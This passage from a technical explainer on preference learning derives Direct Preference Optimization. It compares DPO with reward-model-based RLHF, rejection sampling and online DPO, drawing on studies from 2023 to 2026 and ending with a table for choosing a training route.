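Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the best-known direct method, DPO. It starts from the ideal policy under the KL penalty, π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, and solves that formula for the score:

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z, but the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives

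loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

The algebra holds for the summaries in the earlier example. With a β of 1, the ideal policy lowered the probability of the vague summary, which scored 0, from 0.50 to 0.18, and raised that of the detailed one, which scored 2, from 0.20 to 0.53. The logs of the ratios of new to old probability are −1.03 and +0.97, which differ by 2, the same as the gap between the scores.

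In training, the calculation runs the other way. Suppose a labeller prefers the detailed summary to the vague one, and β is 0.1. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so both log ratios are zero, the predicted chance of the labeller's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Some updates later, the log probability of the detailed summary has risen by 3 nats and that of the vague one has fallen by 5. Their implicit scores are now +0.3 and −0.5, the predicted chance is 69% and the loss is 0.37. With P for that predicted chance, each update is

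change in θ = α · β(1 − P) · ( ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) )

DPO raises the probability of the chosen response, as supervised fine-tuning would, and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that shrinks as the policy gets the pair right. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the model can degenerate into producing nonsense. Every token contributes to the update, but all the tokens in a response get the same weight, so DPO doesn't solve the credit assignment problem. DPO is attractive because it is simple. It needs no sampling during training and uses only two models, the policy and the reference.

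DPO did better than PPO in early tests. With GPT-4 as the judge, summaries from a 6-billion-parameter DPO policy beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In a test on film reviews with a known true reward, DPO also earned more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Those PPO runs had better information than DPO, so they probably fell well short of what PPO can do.

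### Selecting responses for supervised fine-tuning

A developer can also use the reward model without reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring one.

When the reference policy writes four summaries of the beach post, at least one is detailed 59% of the time. If the policy learns to copy the selected summaries exactly, the probability of a detailed summary rises from 0.20 to 0.59 in one round and to 0.97 in a second. In the update rule, the selected response gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. Training is as stable as ordinary fine-tuning, and in the first round the reward model scores only responses from the starting policy, which may be close to its training data. However, the policy learns nothing from the discarded responses,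 and the method favors responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, just as best-of-n sampling does.

Two baselines that Rafailov and colleagues tested suggest that the selection has to be fairly strict. Fine-tuning on the response people chose from each pair hardly improved the summaries. On dialogue, picking the best of 128 responses to each prompt did about as well as DPO. Selecting the better of two responses moves a policy by at most 0.19 nats of KL divergence, compared with 3.86 nats for the best of 128. Neither baseline fully tests rejection sampling, because the first used no reward model and the second involved no training.

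### When both routes should reach the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, turned the data processing argument into a theorem. Any policy defines a way to score responses, which is to add up the log probabilities of their tokens. Suppose that a reward model can express exactly the scores that policies define in this way, and no others. Leaving out the reference policy, the proof is short:

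1. Both routes fit scores to the same comparisons with the same loss. They choose from the same set of scoring functions, so they find the same one, f.
2. On the direct route, f is already the log probability of some policy, and that policy is the result.
3. On the two-stage route, reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy looks for the policy closest in KL divergence to probabilities proportional to e^f. Those are the same policy's probabilities, so it finds that policy again.

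This holds for any number of comparisons, even if their coverage is patchy, as long as the optimisation is exact. By the same argument, DPO and RLHF give the same result when there is a reference policy, provided the model can express the best policies. In practice, a reward model is usually the policy's own network with a different last layer, so the assumption about scores is plausible.

### The two-stage route won anyway

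Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction on the Reddit summaries, with Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained a DPO policy and a reward model on the same human comparisons, starting from the same supervised checkpoint. For the two-stage route, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair for DPO. They called this online DPO, although they sampled the summaries in a single batch before training. Both routes used the same optimiser and settings, so only the training pairs differed.

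Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online DPO, which used no new human judgments, also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass through the original comparisons did. The extra round also improved the policy on the regularised likelihood objective, which is computed without a judge, so a bias in GPT-4o's judgments doesn't explain the gain.

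Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations. One is that a policy's own samples are inherently better to learn from. They argue against it because the reward model labels those samples, so the samples add no information, and one could in theory compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling. But the inequality limits only how much information the data contain, not how easily a short training run can extract it.

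Adding new prompts nearly tripled the data for the online round but barely changed the win rate. If redundant samples made the search easier, as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution, more of them should have helped.

Offline training might also fail to keep the policy near the reference, because its loss covers only the responses in the dataset. This probably contributes to the gap, but adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closed only part of it in earlier studies, and both routes here used the same form of regularisation.

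A fourth possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. The researchers tested this with a narrow dataset of the supervised policy's summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy, but online DPO that started from the supervised policy only matched offline DPO. The reward model's first round of labels brought no advantage when the original pairs already came from the starting policy, so the source of the samples may matter more than the theoretical argument implies.

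The fifth explanation, that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses, turned out to be true. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out comparisons better than summed log probabilities did, and DPO's log ratios predicted them worst. The three ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many new summaries. But this doesn't explain why models with the same starting point and data differ, even on familiar responses.

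### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, that outputs are easier to verify than to generate. A reward model has to detect whether a finished summary mentions the first date, whereas a policy has to assign a probability to the opening word, and the right probability depends on how every possible continuation would turn out.

For example, suppose that after "Going" the reference policy finishes with a summary worth 2 one time in five and a summary worth 0 otherwise. With a β of 1, the ideal policy adjusts the probability of "Going" according to

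log( 0.2 · e² + 0.8 · e⁰ ) = 0.82

DPO has to use the comparisons to learn a number like 0.82 for the policy at every point in every response, whereas the reward model needs only the 2 and the 0.

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to express complicated ones. On this account, the comparisons are enough to find a simple and fairly accurate reward model, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are best for some simple reward. Direct training searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons by accident. According to a second theorem, direct training would reach the same result as RLHF if its search could be restricted to the smaller set, assuming that the policy can exactly express the best policy for the reward model and that the reward implied by the directly trained policy is also simple.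 The only convenient way anyone knows to restrict the search is to fit the reward model first. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the reward model narrows the search without adding information.

If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried to refute the explanation with two such cases. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so writing them took almost no planning. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both a summary and a human-written reference. A model that could score summaries this way for any post would have to contain the references, and could then copy them out.

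| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Using a reward model much smaller than the policy | It selected summaries about as well as a full-sized one |
| Two-word summaries | Online DPO improved the offline policy by about 1 point at most |
| ROUGE-L as the reward | Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO brought a little |
| Training on smaller shares of the comparisons | The gap stayed at 10 to 12 points |

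The results of all four tests fit the hypothesis, but the two cases where the gap vanished could have other explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. A reward model has no access to the reference summary of a new post, so it may have predicted ROUGE-L scores poorly, and a poor reward model would bring no improvement whatever the cause of the usual gap. The hypothesis also implies that the gap will close with enough comparisons, but no experiment had enough. Nobody directly measured how complicated the reward models and policies were. All the evidence comes from summaries and models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the online method was a batch of DPO rather than PPO.

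### Why a policy makes a worse reward model

The strongest challenge is to the claim that a model that struggles to write correct answers will also judge them poorly. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy's log ratios can rank correct answers above wrong ones even if the policy almost never produces a correct answer. The log ratio measures only how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model. With a β of 0.1, a score gap of 0.3 needs a change by a factor of about 20, so a correct answer that the reference model writes once in a billion attempts might still appear only once in 50 million.

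They tested this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to solve but easy to check. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. Its log ratios then identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but none of the routes the model wrote were correct.

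Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of log ratios to their dependence on exact words. An ordinary reward model reads the hidden state after the whole response, which largely reflects its meaning. A log ratio adds up changes to particular tokens, so training that raises "wants tips" needn't raise "asks for advice" and can even lower it. In a small test, both kinds of model learned to prefer four phrases of agreement to four of disagreement. When the phrases were reworded, the ordinary reward models still got every pair right, while the log ratios got about 2% right. The averages for six language models trained on a general set of comparisons were less extreme:

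| Test comparisons | Ordinary reward model | DPO's log ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row shows that the log ratios aren't always worse, and nobody has fully explained why. These results measure how accurately each method scores responses. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between generating and verifying may still explain why the trained policies differ, but it needn't be why DPO's scores are less accurate.

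*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares training directly on the comparisons with training through a separate reward model. With unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, which method does better depends on whether the reward model or the policy is too weak to represent what it has to learn.

| | The reward model can express people's preferences | It can't |
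|---|---|---|
| The policy can express the ideal behaviour | Both routes are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| It can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

With an accurate reward model, RLHF finds the best policy available, while DPO fits the policy to the comparisons as closely as possible, which may produce a different one. A poor reward model hurts only RLHF, since DPO doesn't use one. Shi and colleagues confirmed both cases with a 774-million-parameter model. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model's layers.

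A separate reward model also helps when data is limited and people care about only a few features. Its error can scale as k log d / n, where k of the d features matter and n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's scales as d / n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is 345, so RLHF would need about a third as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants. DPO loses this advantage because the values it has to learn combine the simple reward with the reference policy's probabilities. The proof covers an artificial task with two-token responses and an estimator that can exploit the small number of relevant features. In the experiments, ordinary reward models also predicted preferences better than DPO's log ratios as the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000.

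### DPO overoptimises too

DPO policies still get worse with too much training, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well when GPT-4's win rates replaced the gold reward. With a weak penalty, most policies performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest models declined soonest, and IPO held up better than the other two losses.

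Part of the cause is that the loss depends only on the gap between two responses. In the worked example, the gap would also be 0.8 if the log probability of the chosen summary had fallen by 2 nats and that of the rejected one by 10. In practice, both often fall. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which the comparisons may not cover. A moderate fall does no harm, since win rates at first rose as the chosen responses became less likely.

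Training curves give little warning that a DPO policy is getting worse. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a policy's win rate and either its loss or its accuracy on held-out comparisons. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found that on Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO's held-out accuracy kept improving while the win rate of its responses peaked and then declined. A developer therefore has to judge sampled responses to know when to stop training.

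In the same experiment, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO with a learned reward at small KL divergences, but only GRPO kept improving throughout the range tested. To combine the two, He and colleagues train on the human comparisons with DPO while also using the policy's log ratios to reward its own new responses. The combination beat DPO and several reinforcement learning methods without a separate reward model.

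### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Much of the difference between the routes seems to come from fresh samples rather than from the loss. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and varied how often they updated the copy that generated responses. A ready-made reward model labelled the responses to general prompts, and an automatic check labelled the maths answers.

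| Training | Generating copy updated | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | Every update | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | Every update | 75.2% | 58.1% |

On maths, updating the copy only once every 100 steps worked just as well (58.9%). This makes training more efficient, because many processors can generate responses in parallel without waiting for each update. The experiment doesn't settle the dispute over the six explanations, because the data processing argument doesn't apply to it. The reward model was trained on other comparisons and the maths check used the correct answers, so labels on fresh responses added new information.

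*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that DPO in repeated rounds consistently beats offline DPO, but that generating and labelling new responses each round is expensive. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), which studies cooperation in conversation, used offline methods for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters because of cost and the lack of a suitable reward. In its experiments, DPO's gains were fragile and IPO often made the results worse.

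Smaller studies have found DPO both better and worse than reinforcement learning. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a planner trained with DPO led to success on 21% of tasks, compared with 18% for GRPO. The paper suggests this is because rewards varied greatly in size between instructions, while the planner only had to rank plans for the same instruction. In *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a system that chooses settings for AI agents solved 85.7% of school maths problems after PPO, 81.2% after GRPO and 79.8% after DPO. DPO also needed three times as many trial runs to collect its pairs. Both studies trained on measured task success, so they compare the training methods but don't test whether a learned reward model helps.

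### Choosing a route

Offline DPO is a sensible first attempt for a team with a fixed set of comparisons and little computing power, especially if the responses came from a model close to its own. If the team has enough computing power to generate new responses, fitting a reward model to the same comparisons and using it to label the new responses is probably worth the extra computation. The team can still train on the new pairs with the DPO loss, so it doesn't need PPO.

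| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons, small budget | Offline DPO with a modest KL divergence, stopped early by judging samples |
| Very short outputs, or a reward model that would be much weaker than the policy | DPO |
| A good reward model, and a team that wants the simplest training | Rejection sampling |
| Long responses, few comparisons, and enough computation to sample | A reward model with semi-online DPO or reinforcement learning |
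| An automatic check, or a reliable reward model trained on broader data | Online DPO or GRPO |
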